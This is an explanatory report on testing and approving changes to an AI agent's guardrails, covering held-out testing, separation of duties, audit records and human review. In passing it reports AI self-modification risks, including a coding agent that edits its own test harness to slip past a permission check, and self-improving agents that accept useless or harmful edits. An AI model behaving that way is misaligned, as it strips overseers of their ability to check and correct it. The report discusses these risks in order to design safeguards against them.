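Uber's team had revised its lists of allowed intents using the same PAGE messages it then scored them on, so Pal and colleagues repeated the exercise on separate parts of the benchmark. In a two-way split, the first version of the lists scored 92.4% on one half. The team revised the lists using the errors there, and the new version scored 96.0% on the other half. In a three-way split, accuracy rose from 91.9% to 96.1% after one revision and to 96.7% after a second.

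The first revision clearly helped. Its gain of 3.6 points between halves of about 1,000 messages is too large to attribute to chance. The benefit of the second revision is less certain, because a gain of 0.6 points in parts of roughly 700 messages is only about four messages. Each version was also tested on a different part, so the third version may have had easier messages. Running the second and third versions on the same part would have removed that doubt with little extra work.

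Higher accuracy can also hide an increase in one type of error. The second revision lowered false allows from 5.1% to 2.7% but raised false blocks from 2.7% to 3.9%. At the refund shop's volumes, changes of that size would stop 48 more violations a week and block about 2,400 more legitimate actions. The revision had higher accuracy, but a shop that had promised its customers quick refunds would probably consider it worse.

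### A rule for accepting a candidate

Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, published in November, proposes a rule that makes such trades explicit. Let Δ be the candidate's average score on some measure minus the score of a comparison version on the same cases, with higher scores better. The candidate passes if it meets three conditions:

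1. On at least one target measure, Δ ≥ δ, where δ is the smallest gain that would justify a release.
2. On every protected measure, Δ ≥ −ε, where ε is the largest loss the organisation will tolerate.
3. It passes every mandatory check, however well it scores elsewhere.

The organisation chooses the measures and the values of δ and ε before testing. It then freezes the candidate before drawing fresh test cases. If somebody edits the candidate in response to the results, the edited version is a new candidate and needs new cases.

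The refund shop could make the false-block rate its target, with δ at 0.2 percentage points. Rule R4 causes about 580 false blocks a week, or 0.29 points, so fully repairing it would be enough to meet δ. The protected measure could be the share of violations caught, with ε at 1 point, which would let through up to 20 more violations a week. A mandatory check might be that no refund exceeds the price paid. Lonkar recommends such hard limits for rare but severe events, because averages dilute those events. For example, newly letting through one disclosure of a customer's home address among 2,000 weekly violations would raise the false-allow rate by only 0.05 points.

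The candidate is compared with the current version on target measures, but with a fixed reference version on protected measures. If protected measures also used the current version, small losses could build up unnoticed. Five releases that each lost 0.9 points against their predecessor would all pass a 1-point margin but lose 4.5 points in total. When the reference becomes obsolete, its replacement has to pass a test against it, and whatever loss that test allows counts towards the total.

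The true Δ is unknown, so the rule uses a cautious estimate of it. Lonkar starts with the observed difference and subtracts allowances for sampling error and for bias in the judge that scores the cases. The result must exceed δ or −ε. A candidate can therefore be accepted, rejected or left inconclusive. It is inconclusive if the test shows neither an acceptable result nor a bad one. The current guardrail stays in force after a rejection or an inconclusive result, but the log should distinguish the two, since an inconclusive candidate might pass a larger test.

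The allowance for the judge matters because a judge may prefer the candidate's style. Lonkar simulated series of ten candidates in which the judge overrated each one by 0.25 on the target measure. The rule accepted at least one harmful candidate in 2,997 of 3,000 series without the allowance, and in none with it. But the allowance depends on a separate sample of cases that compares the judge with a more trusted procedure. When that sample was unrepresentative and showed a bias of only 0.05, the full rule accepted harmful candidates in all 3,000 series. Lonkar has tried the rule only in simulation, so its value for a working agent is still unknown.

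### Six new misses in 300 violations

Suppose the employee's draft also rewords the fraud rule so that the guardrail stops blocking customers who write "this isn't fraud, it just leaks". An engineer freezes both edits as version 13 and runs versions 12 and 13 on 300 held-out violations.

| | Version 13 catches | Version 13 misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 12 catches | 279 | 6 | 285 |
| Version 12 misses | 1 | 14 | 15 |
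| Total | 280 | 20 | 300 |

The versions disagree on seven cases, and only those bear on which is better. If the two were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss. A one-sided sign test gives the chance that at least six of the seven would go against version 13:

p = (7 + 1) / 2⁷ = 0.0625

That is above the usual 5% limit, so the engineer could truthfully report no statistically significant loss. But version 13 caught five fewer violations overall, a loss of 1.7 points, which is more than the 1-point margin. At the shop's volumes, it would miss an estimated 33 more violations a week.

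The p-value is a poor guide because a small test often misses real harm. If version 13's true rates of new misses and new catches matched those in the table, a test on 300 violations would reach significance only about 44% of the time. A team that releases any version without a significant loss would therefore release this guardrail more often than not, and testing on fewer cases would make release even more likely.

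The adoption rule requires evidence that any loss from the candidate is below 1 point, not just a lack of proof that there is a loss. On these figures, the loss could be as large as about 3 points at 95% confidence, so version 13 does not pass. Even a tie, with three new misses and three new catches, would have been inconclusive, because the loss could still be about 1.3 points. *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) also places the burden of proof on the change, for agents that edit their own instructions. Its gate accepts an edit only when the edit's wins reliably outweigh its losses, and otherwise leaves the agent unchanged.

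The shop may decide that 580 fewer false blocks are worth 33 more violations and set a wider margin for the next candidate. If it widens the margin for this candidate after seeing the result, the margin no longer constrains the decision.

Testing the R4 and fraud rule edits separately would show how many of the six new misses each one causes. Draft C's R4 never counts more days than the old R4 did, so it cannot catch a violation that the old one allowed, and the one new catch must come from the fraud rule. But the new R4 can miss violations that the old one stopped by accident. For example, if a customer asks for a second refund 36 days after buying a kettle, version 12 blocks it for the wrong reason. Once R4 is correct, some other rule has to stop that payment.

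### How many cases a margin needs

The number of cases depends on the margin and on how often the two versions disagree. If the candidate is in fact no worse, this approximation gives the number needed for an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that any loss is below ε:

n ≈ 6.2 × d / ε²

Here *d* is the share of cases on which the versions disagree, which is 7/300, or 2.3%, in the example.

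| Margin | Extra violations a week that it allows | Violations needed in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 40 | about 360 |
| 1 point | 20 | about 1,440 |
| 0.5 points | 10 | about 5,770 |

Halving the margin requires four times as many cases. About half of the shop's blocks are real violations, so people would have to read roughly 2,900 blocks to find 1,440 violations, all of which version 12 had already caught.

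Running both versions on a whole week of stored actions and labeling only those on which the versions disagree takes less work. In the example, version 13 would newly allow about 580 legitimate refunds and perhaps 40 violations, so people would read around 620 actions to compare the versions on all 2,000 of the week's violations.

Lonkar's own formula requires many more test cases. Its sampling allowance is √(2 ln(1/e) / n), where *e* is the accepted chance of error and *n* is the number of cases. With 300 cases and a 5% chance of error, the allowance is 14 points. In one of Lonkar's planning examples, the true effect is 10 points clear of the threshold, yet the first candidate still needs 16,913 test cases for each measure, plus 67,651 to check the judge. The hundredth candidate needs 231,929 in all. The formula requires so many because it does not account for the fact that two versions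 of a guardrail agree on nearly everything. The shop can adopt the three conditions but use a calculation that needs fewer cases.

### What happens when a team reuses its test set

Suppose version 13 fails and the employee keeps writing new drafts. A draft that is no better than version 12 but changes the result on ten test cases has a 38% chance of scoring higher by luck. After five such drafts, the chance that at least one has scored higher is about 91%, provided their results are independent.

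The problem gets worse when the employee uses the test results to revise the drafts. The employee might read the six newly missed violations and write an exception for each. Version 13 would then score 2 points higher on the same 300 cases, but the shop would have learned nothing about violations outside those cases.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how much reusing a held-out set can inflate the score on it. The researchers generated 20,000 cases, each with 10,000 attributes and a random label, so no classifier could be right more than half the time on new data. They held out half of the cases. A simulated analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both halves, then built a classifier from the best 500. It scored over 63% on the held-out set and 50% on new data, although the analyst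 had used the held-out cases only to choose attributes, not to train the classifier.

Thresholdout limits what the analyst can learn about the held-out set. If the training and held-out scores are close, the analyst receives only a confirmation. If they differ by more than a threshold, the analyst receives the held-out score with random noise added, which uses part of a fixed budget. When the budget runs out, the team needs a new held-out set. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) describes a stricter method that gives only yes-or-no answers.

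In *PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026), small language models repeatedly revised their own instructions for solving maths problems and kept any change that scored higher on the same 40 problems. When the available edits included one real improvement and many useless ones, 30–42% of the accepted changes did not help on a separate set of 120 problems. When no large improvement was available, the models still accepted 13 to 21 changes per run, and at least 72% of those were useless or harmful.

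In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a language model improve a program that classifies forest land, with up to eight proposals in each of 200 rounds. Keeping whichever version scored best led to 75 false acceptances out of about 390 over thirty runs. A test set five times as large barely helped, with 71 out of about 426. Reusing the test set inflated the final gain by only about 0.4 points, on a real gain of 7. Most of the harm came from accepting changes that did nothing useful. In a guardrail, such changes would mean more rules to maintain and more chances to break something.

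Each remedy has its price:

- **Fresh cases for every candidate.** This is the cleanest solution, and Lonkar's rule requires it. ZayxShawn objects that a self-modifying agent rarely has a stream of new labelled data. A busy shop does have one, since reading about 600 blocks yields 300 new violations. The old test cases can then move to the discovery pool.
- **A test that allows for repeated looks.** In ZayxShawn's method, a candidate's score starts at 1. It rises by half whenever only the candidate gets a case right and halves whenever only the current version does. The candidate passes on reaching 20, which takes eight wins without a loss, or ten wins and one loss. A useless candidate has at most a 5% chance of ever getting there, however often someone checks. But the limit applies to each candidate separately, so a hundred useless ones could still produce about five false acceptances.
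- **A stricter standard for every comparison.** Sun and colleagues divided a 5% chance of error equally among all 1,600 possible comparisons. This prevented false acceptances, but with the smaller test set the program improved by only 2.35 points instead of 7.
- **Withholding the results.** In Sun and colleagues' own method, REUSE, the proposer learns only whether a candidate passed, and the standard rises with each round and each acceptance. It made no false acceptances and still gained 7 points.

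REUSE would be harder to use in the refund shop. By its formula, the smallest gain that a test on 2,000 cases with 2.3% disagreement can reliably detect is about 1.1 points for the first candidate and about 1.9 points for the tenth, if three earlier candidates have passed. The employee would also never see the six new misses and would have to look for similar mistakes in the discovery pool. Testing on fresh cases is simpler for a shop that releases a few guardrail versions a year.

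### What replay cannot show

All of these tests run the candidate on stored cases, a method known as replay. A stored trace is good evidence up to the first decision where the candidate and the old guardrail differ. After that, it records only what happened under the old guardrail.

The kettle trace, for example, ends with a complaint that version 13 would have prevented. The test is still valid because the shop's terms determine which decision was right. Testing is harder when version 13 blocks a refund that version 12 allowed, such as one for a broken lamp. After the block, the agent might ask for a photograph, offer store credit or split the payment into two smaller refunds that the guardrail allows. The stored trace doesn't include what the agent would have done, so replay can show that the block was correct but not whether it prevented the shop from losing the money.

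Running the agent again with a simulated customer fills in the missing part of the conversation, but the result is only as realistic as the simulation. Lonkar points out that comparing two versions on the same case may be impossible if a change alters which tasks the agent can take on or which tools it has. The alternatives are to compare the versions on matched sets of similar cases or to assign live requests to them at random.

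Customers will adapt as well. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) describes the general problem that deploying an edit changes the distribution of cases used to judge it. Once customers learn that the 30 days run from delivery, more of them will ask for refunds in the fifth week after buying, and some will misstate when the parcel arrived. Even a careful sample of April's traces will contain few such requests.

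### The Self-Healing Harness

*Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, September 2026) provides the best count so far of how often a fix that works on its own case causes harm elsewhere. The paper's software monitors an agent for signs of failure and prompts it to write itself a rule that would prevent the failure next time. A separate program, which the agent cannot edit, determines whether the rule becomes permanent. The rules are instructions for an agent rather than guardrail rules, but a guardrail team would run the same test.

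Where possible, the program reruns up to three earlier failures with the new rule in force, along with up to two protected cases, which are sessions where the agent did at least some things well. Scores range from 0 to 1. The rule passes if it raises the relevant score by at least 0.05 on one of the failures and no score on any of the cases falls by 0.05 or more.

The researchers made 16 matched comparisons of an agent with and without the harness. They used four models and three benchmarks, which covered everyday apps, command-line work, and customer service for an airline and a shop. The agents proposed 2,306 rules, and 1,244 (54%) passed.

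| How the program decided | Passed | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | 420 | 383 | 803 |
| Forward trial | 824 | 679 | 1,503 |
| Total | 1,244 | 1,062 | 2,306 |

Of the 383 rules that failed on replay, 172 did not fix the original failure, and the other 211 fixed it but made a protected case worse. Those 211 were a third of the 631 rules that fixed the original failure. A team that checked only whether the original failure was fixed would have accepted all 211.

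That proportion could be too high or too low. Each test used only two protected cases, chosen without regard to what the rule was about, so the tests must have missed much of the damage. But agents behave differently from one run to the next, and a drop of 0.05 on one of several scores can happen by chance. Tayebati and colleagues did not measure how often a second replay would have led to the same verdict.

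Replay settled only about a third of the proposals. When replay was unavailable or inconclusive, the program ran a forward trial, which used the rule for three more sessions and checked whether the failure became rarer. The forward trial has no protected cases, so it cannot detect whether the rule causes damage elsewhere. If there was no earlier record, the program counted the failure as having occurred in every session, which made almost any rule look helpful. On the command-line benchmark, replay would have required rebuilding the whole environment for each test, so every rule went to a forward trial, and all 70 passed. On the airline tasks, the software miscounted turns and ended many replays before the relevant behaviour appeared. A guardrail team should therefore check that a replay reaches the decision it is meant to test.

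The average task score, which gives credit for partly finished tasks, was higher with the harness in all 16 comparisons, though only two of the gains were statistically clear. The share of tasks completed on the first attempt rose in 14 comparisons, stayed the same in one and fell in one. The researchers did not run a version that accepted every proposed rule, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the testing rather than the rules themselves. Including the repairs, the harness raised costs by 72%, and tasks took 1.7 to 7 times as long.

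Rules that passed one at a time could still do harm together. In one comparison on the app tasks, the agent averaged 13 active rules in the first quarter of the run and 70 in the last, and its advantage over the unmodified agent fell from +0.017 to −0.016. The program retested the full set of rules, but only on stored failures, and it looked for drops of at least 0.05 in a single case, so it could not detect a small decline spread over many tasks. To catch such a decline, the refund shop would have to run each complete version of its guardrail against the fixed reference on a fresh random sample, even when the latest edit changes a single word.

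## Deciding who may propose, approve and release a change

After a candidate passes its tests, someone with the authority to release it must still do so. If the employee who drafted version 13 could also relabel the six violations it newly missed, widen the 1-point margin or copy the file into production, that employee could get around the tests. Separation of duties prevents this by giving those powers to different people or programs. Accountants use the same control when they stop one clerk from both approving and paying an invoice.

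### Keeping approval out of the proposer's reach

Uber's proposer can't approve or release its own drafts, and Pal and colleagues say that every activation of a new policy requires independent human review. Teams manage their own agents' lists through a self-service registry, and new versions go out as configuration changes after peer review. The paper doesn't specify whether the reviewer may belong to the team that wants the change. A teammate working to the same deadline would not be very independent, so the refund shop should pick a reviewer who gains nothing from a quick release.

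Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* that when an update changes the process by which a system improves itself, approval must stay with an authority that the update cannot modify or replace.

A shop could break this rule by accident. Suppose one configuration file holds R4, the pass marks, and the list of people who must approve a change. A proposer could submit a draft that fixes R4 but also deletes the finance manager from the list. If the release program reads the list from the new file, it won't require the finance manager's approval for that draft. The program should read the list from a separate file that the proposer cannot edit.

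An update can also weaken approval by changing the tests. Gong and colleagues mention a coding agent that modifies its test harness instead of bypassing a permission check directly, so the original tests no longer detect what it does. A second checker helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two judge models that each miss 20% of bad changes would together miss 4% if their errors were independent, but still 20% if they missed the same changes.

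In the refund shop, the permissions could look like this:

| Who | Can | Cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Proposer (employee or program) | Read the discovery pool and edit a copy of the rules | Read held-out cases, change labels, approve or release |
| Adjudicator | Decide disputed labels before the test | Change a held-out label alone once results exist |
| Test program | Run the frozen candidate and add results to a log | Edit the candidate or delete results |
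| Approver | Accept or refuse one exact candidate | Edit it, or approve their own draft |
| Release program | Put an approved candidate into production | Release anything without a matching approval |
| Owner of the process | Change pass marks, roles and permissions | Do so alone, or for a candidate already under test |

Limiting approval to one exact candidate requires a technical check. The approver signs the file's hash, a short code that in practice changes whenever anyone alters the file. Just before release, the release program recomputes the hash and checks that it matches the signed one. Without this check, somebody could change "30 days" to "300 days" after the approval.

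A shop with a single engineer can still separate the duties. The engineer drafts the change, a store manager approves it, and software runs the tests and the release. The weak point is the engineer's administrator account, which can probably override every rule in the table. The manager should at least get an alert whenever someone uses that account.

### What the audit record must hold

Gong and colleagues propose linking each accepted update to its source, the test evidence, whoever verified it, any change in permissions, and whatever depends on it. The shop's record for version 13 might read as follows.

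| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Exact change | R4 counts from delivery to the customer's request; fraud rule reworded; hash of the file |
| Source | Kettle complaint of 9 April; 60 false blocks in the labelled sample |
| Proposer | Name of the employee |
| Evidence | 300 held-out violations: 6 new misses, 1 new catch; margin of 1 point, with the date someone set it |
| Verifier | Name of the engineer; versions of the test set and of any judge model |
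| Permissions | Guardrail can now read the date of the customer's first request |
| Dependencies | Rule for lost parcels; the agent's standard reply about refund periods |
| Decision | Inconclusive, not approved; version 12 stays in force |

The permissions entry is easy to forget because a date correction doesn't look like a request for access to more customer data. The dependencies matter if the shop releases the change and later withdraws it, because restoring the old R4 alone would leave the agent quoting the new refund period to customers.

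Version 13 failed, but its record is still worth keeping. Gong and colleagues propose a measure of whether an approval process favours risky updates, and it requires data on the rejected ones:

selection shift = Σ pₖrₖ − Σ qₖrₖ

Here *rₖ* is the risk of draft *k* when applied to the same starting version, *qₖ* is its share of the proposals, and *pₖ* is its share after selection. In their example, two drafts have harmful-action rates of 10% and 30%, an average of 20%. A process that always picks the second has a rate 10 percentage points above that average. This could happen in a shop whose managers prefer drafts that reduce complaints, even if no single approval looks careless.

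### Sorting changes by the approval they need

If every edit needs two signatures, people will start signing without reading. Gong and colleagues suggest that safeguards should increase with an update's scope, persistence and potential to spread. For a guardrail, it also matters whether the change loosens or tightens control and how easily the affected actions can be reversed.

Loosening a rule usually deserves more scrutiny than tightening it, because customers rarely complain when they receive a refund they weren't owed. But tightening can also cause harm, as R4 shows.

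Changes to a numerical threshold need the same scrutiny as other changes, even though they look like routine tuning. In one run of the automatic tuner from OpenAI's guide, the off-topic check flagged about half of the sixteen test messages, and the tuner scored none of those flags as correct. It then lowered the threshold again, which could only produce more flags.

Whether a mistake can be undone depends on the action. The shop can pay a wrongly blocked refund a day later, but it can't take back a home address that the agent has sent to a stranger. Some wrong blocks can't be undone either. If the guardrail wrongly stops a customer from cancelling an order, the parcel may leave the warehouse before anyone notices.

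| Change | Example | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| Affects no decision | Correcting a comment in the rule file | Automatic, if replay confirms that no decision changes |
| Tightens a rule on reversible actions | Requiring a photograph for refunds above $200 | One person who did not draft it |
| Loosens a rule on reversible actions | The new R4 | The owner of the refund policy, with full test results |
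| Affects irreversible actions | Letting the agent send an order's address to a new email account | Two people, one responsible for privacy |
| Affects several agents | A new entry on a shared blocklist | The owner of each agent |
| Alters tests, pass marks or approval rights | Widening the margin from 1 point to 2 | The owner of the process and a second person, before any candidate that would benefit |

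The shop shouldn't rely on the proposer to say which row applies. Software can replay a week of stored actions through the old and new versions and list everything newly allowed or newly blocked. The new R4 only allows more actions, while a retrained model will nearly always allow some and block others, so it should go through the stricter approval. Since a week may contain no examples of a rare action, any edit that mentions a tool with irreversible effects should need two people, whatever the replay shows.

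Shared rules have their own row because one rule can affect agents that do different jobs. If someone added "asks to send money to a new account" to Uber's central blocklist, it might suit a travel agent but stop a banking agent from doing its job.

If small changes need no approval, the shop should measure their size from the last version that a person approved. Otherwise a proposer who is allowed to move a threshold by 0.02 at a time could move it by 0.20 over ten releases without approval.

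### Emergency blocks

Normal approval is too slow during an attack. Suppose the shop notices on a Friday evening that people are using stolen order numbers to claim refunds to new cards, about 20 an hour at $150 each. The employee on call should be able to block all refunds to new cards immediately, without a test or a second person's approval.

The block will also stop honest customers. If 500 a day normally ask for a refund to a new card, it wrongly stops about 21 an hour. Assuming each costs $10 in support work and lost goodwill, the block costs about $210 an hour, compared with the $3,000 an hour it saves. The block would still be worth imposing if the employee had overestimated the fraud tenfold.

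If the attackers give up after six hours, the block has saved $18,000, and from then on it only does harm. Left in place for a week, it would stop 3,500 legitimate refunds, nearly as many as all the guardrail's blocks in an ordinary week, at a cost of $35,000. Deciding quickly to block is therefore safe only if the block is short. The guardrail should store an expiry time with the block, perhaps 12 hours after it starts, and lift it automatically. A different person should read a sample of what the block has stopped before deciding whether to renew it.

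Some cases are much worse than the $10 average, such as a customer who needs the refund to pay rent. Holding the requests for an employee to check would do less damage than blocking them. But checking 41 requests an hour at five minutes each would take more than three people, so the shop might block requests overnight and switch to holding them when staff arrive.

The employee on call should be able to use the emergency power only to add blocks. If that employee could also loosen rules, someone could exploit this with a convincing story and a claim of urgency. When a faulty release blocks too much, the shop can restore the previous version, which somebody has already approved.

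Letting software impose emergency blocks could also let attackers trigger them deliberately. If twenty suspicious requests in an hour automatically stopped all refunds to new cards, anyone could block those refunds for every customer by sending twenty fake requests.

Someone other than the employee who imposed the block should review it within a day or two. The reviewer labels a sample of the stopped requests, arranges payment of the legitimate ones and decides whether the shop needs a permanent rule. If it does, the draft rule goes through the usual tests and approval.

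### How much of the approval to automate

OpenAI recommends having a developer approve each code change at first, then automating more as the team comes to trust its tests. The best argument for automating more is that the guardrail wrongly blocks about 83 more refunds each day that a correct fix for R4 waits in a queue. If people have never rejected a candidate that passed the tests, their approval seems to add only delay.

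OpenAI doesn't specify how much evidence is enough to establish trust. If people refused none of 60 candidates that had passed the tests, the rule of three implies that they might still refuse up to 5% of later ones. A company with four releases a year would need 15 years to collect that record, while one with hundreds of agents could do it in months.

Jamshidi, Shahabi and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent LLM Governance for Safe Two-Timescale Reinforcement Learning in SDN-IoT Defense*, go further and leave people out of routine approval. Their system protects a network of connected devices. Small trained agents on the network's switches decide whether to allow, slow, drop or quarantine traffic. At longer intervals, a language model reads a summary of recent events and proposes edits to the rules those agents follow, such as forbidding quarantine while the central controller is overloaded.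 An edit can only change a fixed set of things:

- which of the listed actions the agents may take
- thresholds, within set ranges
- the weights of the agents' goals
- caps on how often they act.

Before an edit takes effect, it must pass a safety check written in code and a stress test in which detection, delay and controller load must not worsen beyond set margins. A model acting as judge must also approve the edit, but it cannot override a failed check. If a model's output is unusable or the service is down, the old rules stay in force.

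The argument for this design is that attack traffic changes faster than people can meet to discuss it, and that the fixed limits contain the judge's mistakes. Serious overloads fell from 11.6% to 2.3% of simulated runs. The system accepted 11 of 25 proposed edits. Of the 14 it rejected, 7 violated the hard safety limits, so more than a quarter of the model's proposals were unsafe by the system's own standard. That is a good reason to have the coded check. The judge's contribution is less clear, since the paper attributes the rejections to the coded criteria. The same small model, GPT-4o-mini, also diagnosed the problems and designed the stress tests, so its blind spots could affect every stage. All experiments ran on an emulated network on one workstation.

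Limits on settings also don't directly limit harm. Lowering the shop's fraud threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 might be within the permitted range and still double the number of false blocks.

Uber and Meituan keep a person involved in every release. The strongest reason to do this is that tests can share the mistake they are supposed to catch. A test set built from the old R4 would repeat R4's mistake, but a manager who knows the refund terms might notice it. Human approval also takes very little time per decision, even if each review lasts two hours, because with four releases a year, each version of the shop's guardrail decides about 2.6 million actions.

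Human approval also doesn't have to make releases slow. Pal and colleagues say peer-reviewed configuration changes let Uber iterate quickly and safely, because staff can update a policy without redeploying the software that serves the model. The refund shop has few releases, so having a person approve each one is the better choice. The argument for automating approval is stronger where rules must change within minutes and the permitted edits are narrow.

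### Approving a range of changes in advance

A person can also approve a defined range of changes once and let staff or software release any change within it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices that use AI, through predetermined change control plans. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI Enabled Device* (2024) explains that the manufacturer submits the plan with its initial marketing application. Once the FDA has authorised the listed changes, the manufacturer can make them without a new application.

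A predetermined change control plan should describe the intended modifications, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact, according to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan for AI-enabled device software*. The FDA finalised its guidance in December 2024 and issued the current version in August 2025. The guidance includes a flowchart and explains which modifications still need a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). According to Knobbe Martens, FDA guidance is not legally enforceable by itself. A manufacturer gets permission to make the planned changes when its particular plan is authorised.

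The refund shop could write a similar plan for its fraud check:

- **Modifications:** an employee may set the threshold anywhere from 0.65 to 0.80.
- **Method:** each new setting must meet the existing pass marks on fresh cases.
- **Impact:** the plan gives the expected false blocks and false allows at both ends of the range.

Anything else, such as letting the agent issue refunds to gift cards, would need ordinary approval.

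Thresholds suit this approach because their effects are ordered. The check blocks every action at 0.65 that it blocks at 0.80, so testing both thresholds puts limits on the errors at any threshold between them. Reworded rules and retrained models aren't ordered this way, so testing two versions reveals little about a third. A plan for retraining has to specify the training method and the final tests as well as the data. Meituan used the same repairs with three training methods, which produced one good model and two bad ones.

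A plan can also go out of date. The range that managers approved in April may be wrong by December if the shop starts selling gift cards or attackers change their methods. So the plan should have an expiry date, and the shop should suspend it when the policy changes.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers to design systems that the Act classifies as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. The article does not require a person to approve every update.

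Under Article 15 of the Act, developers of systems that keep learning after release must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. A guardrail can create such a loop. If one version wrongly blocks a certain kind of refund, a later version trained on its traces may block even more of them.

A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a high-risk system meets the AI Act's requirements. Under the current text, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a change is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that keep learning, Article 43 exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and documented.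 The exemption resembles the FDA's plans, but most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems carry out the assessment themselves, so no outside body approves their planned changes.

These requirements do not apply yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. Stand-alone high-risk systems must comply from 2 December 2027, and AI safety components in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. Systems intended for public authorities may have until 2 August 2030. A system already on the market before its deadline is generally exempt until its design changes significantly, so a major update to an old hiring agent and its guardrail could make the whole system subject to the rules.

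The stand-alone category covers uses such as hiring, education, credit, insurance, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The Act can apply to companies outside the EU if people use the system's output in the EU. A business that develops an agent and puts it into service under its own name is a provider, while one that uses somebody else's agent is a deployer and has fewer duties. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

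An agent that only handles refunds is not in a high-risk category, but a rule that has applied since 2 August 2026 requires the shop to make sure customers know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. If the shop later let the agent assess customers' creditworthiness to decide who may pay in instalments, that use would be high-risk.

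## What human reviewers check and how often they catch problems

Someone approving a release can catch only the mistakes that are visible in the available evidence. The results for version 13 of the shop's guardrail were inconclusive, so suppose the employee drops the fraud edit and submits the new R4 alone as version 14. An engineer replays a fresh week of stored actions through versions 12 and 14. People label the flipped cases, the actions on which the two versions decide differently. The refund policy's owner then gets a one-page sheet.

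### A review sheet for the refund rule

| Item | Version 14 |
|---|---|
| Exact change | R4 counts 30 days from delivery to the customer's request, instead of from purchase to the proposed refund. It no longer applies to items with no delivery date. Nothing else differs from version 12. |
| Traces behind it | Kettle refund of 8 April; 60 false blocks from the labelled sample, each with a link |
| Newly allowed | 592 actions in the week: 580 legitimate, 12 violations |
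| Newly blocked | None |
| False blocks | 1.00% → 0.71% of legitimate actions. Required gain: 0.2 points |
| Violations caught | 95.0% → 94.4%. The loss is below 0.97 points at 95% confidence. Permitted loss: 1 point |
| Known gaps | Replay can't show how customers will react to the new rule; lost parcels depend on another rule |
| Rollback plan | Restore version 12 together with the agent's old reply about refund periods |

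The owner can use the exact change to confirm that there is no second edit, and the traces to see whether the kettle was a typical case. The owner can also check that the entry for newly blocked actions is "None". This edit only loosens R4, so even one newly blocked refund would point to a bug.

Version 14 meets every pass mark and raises overall accuracy from 98.96% to 99.24%. But when the owner reads the twelve newly allowed violations, she finds the same mistake in all of them. Each customer had already received store credit for the item and then asked for the money as well. The shop's rule against refunding an order twice covers only earlier card refunds, and the old R4 had stopped these twelve only by accident.

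The tests missed this pattern. The settled test case about a second kettle refund passes because both refunds go to a card. The hard limit on refunds passes because no single payment exceeds the price. A held-out set of 300 violations would contain about two such cases on average, and one set in six would contain none. A loss of 0.6 points might be acceptable if it came from unrelated requests, but customers can learn this trick and repeat it.

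The owner sends version 14 back, and the employee extends the duplicate-refund rule to cover store credit. On another fresh week of data, version 15 newly allows about 580 legitimate refunds and no violations, and the owner approves it.

The sheet should also link to the violations first among the flipped cases, with similar ones grouped together. In a list sorted by date, only one in 49 would have been a violation, and the owner might have stopped reading before noticing what the violations had in common.

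Most approval screens for agents give reviewers much less information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), file differences and plans are the most informative, but most prompts in production show a raw one-line command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 31 reports, the prompt did not show what the command would do. For example, a person who approves "python3 setup.py" allows whatever code that script contains to run. A sheet that showed only R4's new wording would also leave reviewers unable to see what the change would do.

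### Automation bias

People may also overlook evidence in front of them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The strength of this bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 2,784 online participants checked greenhouse-gas emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong accepted more wrong figures than those who did not have to. A bonus for accuracy made no consistent difference. Attitudes mattered more than age, sex or other demographic factors, and people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors.

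The refund shop could easily create the same incentive. If approving a candidate takes one click and refusing it takes a written report, a tired owner will lean towards approval. Asking for a short written reason for either decision would make the effort more equal.

The owner of a refund policy may be more careful than crowdworkers checking emissions tables, who have little at stake. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine studies found automation bias and four did not. The evidence for the bias was much weaker in studies where experts did tasks from their own work. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes most research on oversight for being conceptual or using artificial checking tasks.

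Complexity also affects software developers' reviews. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 385 participants accepted or rejected a proposed code revision. They accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex. Whether the revision was labeled as a person's or an AI's had no statistically supported effect.

Developers expect to be stricter with AI-written changes than the experiment suggests. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners, of whom 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change if doubts remained, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one. The survey asked about whole changes and the experiment tested single revisions, so the results don't strictly conflict. Still, labelling a draft "written by AI" may not make the shop's reviewers more careful.

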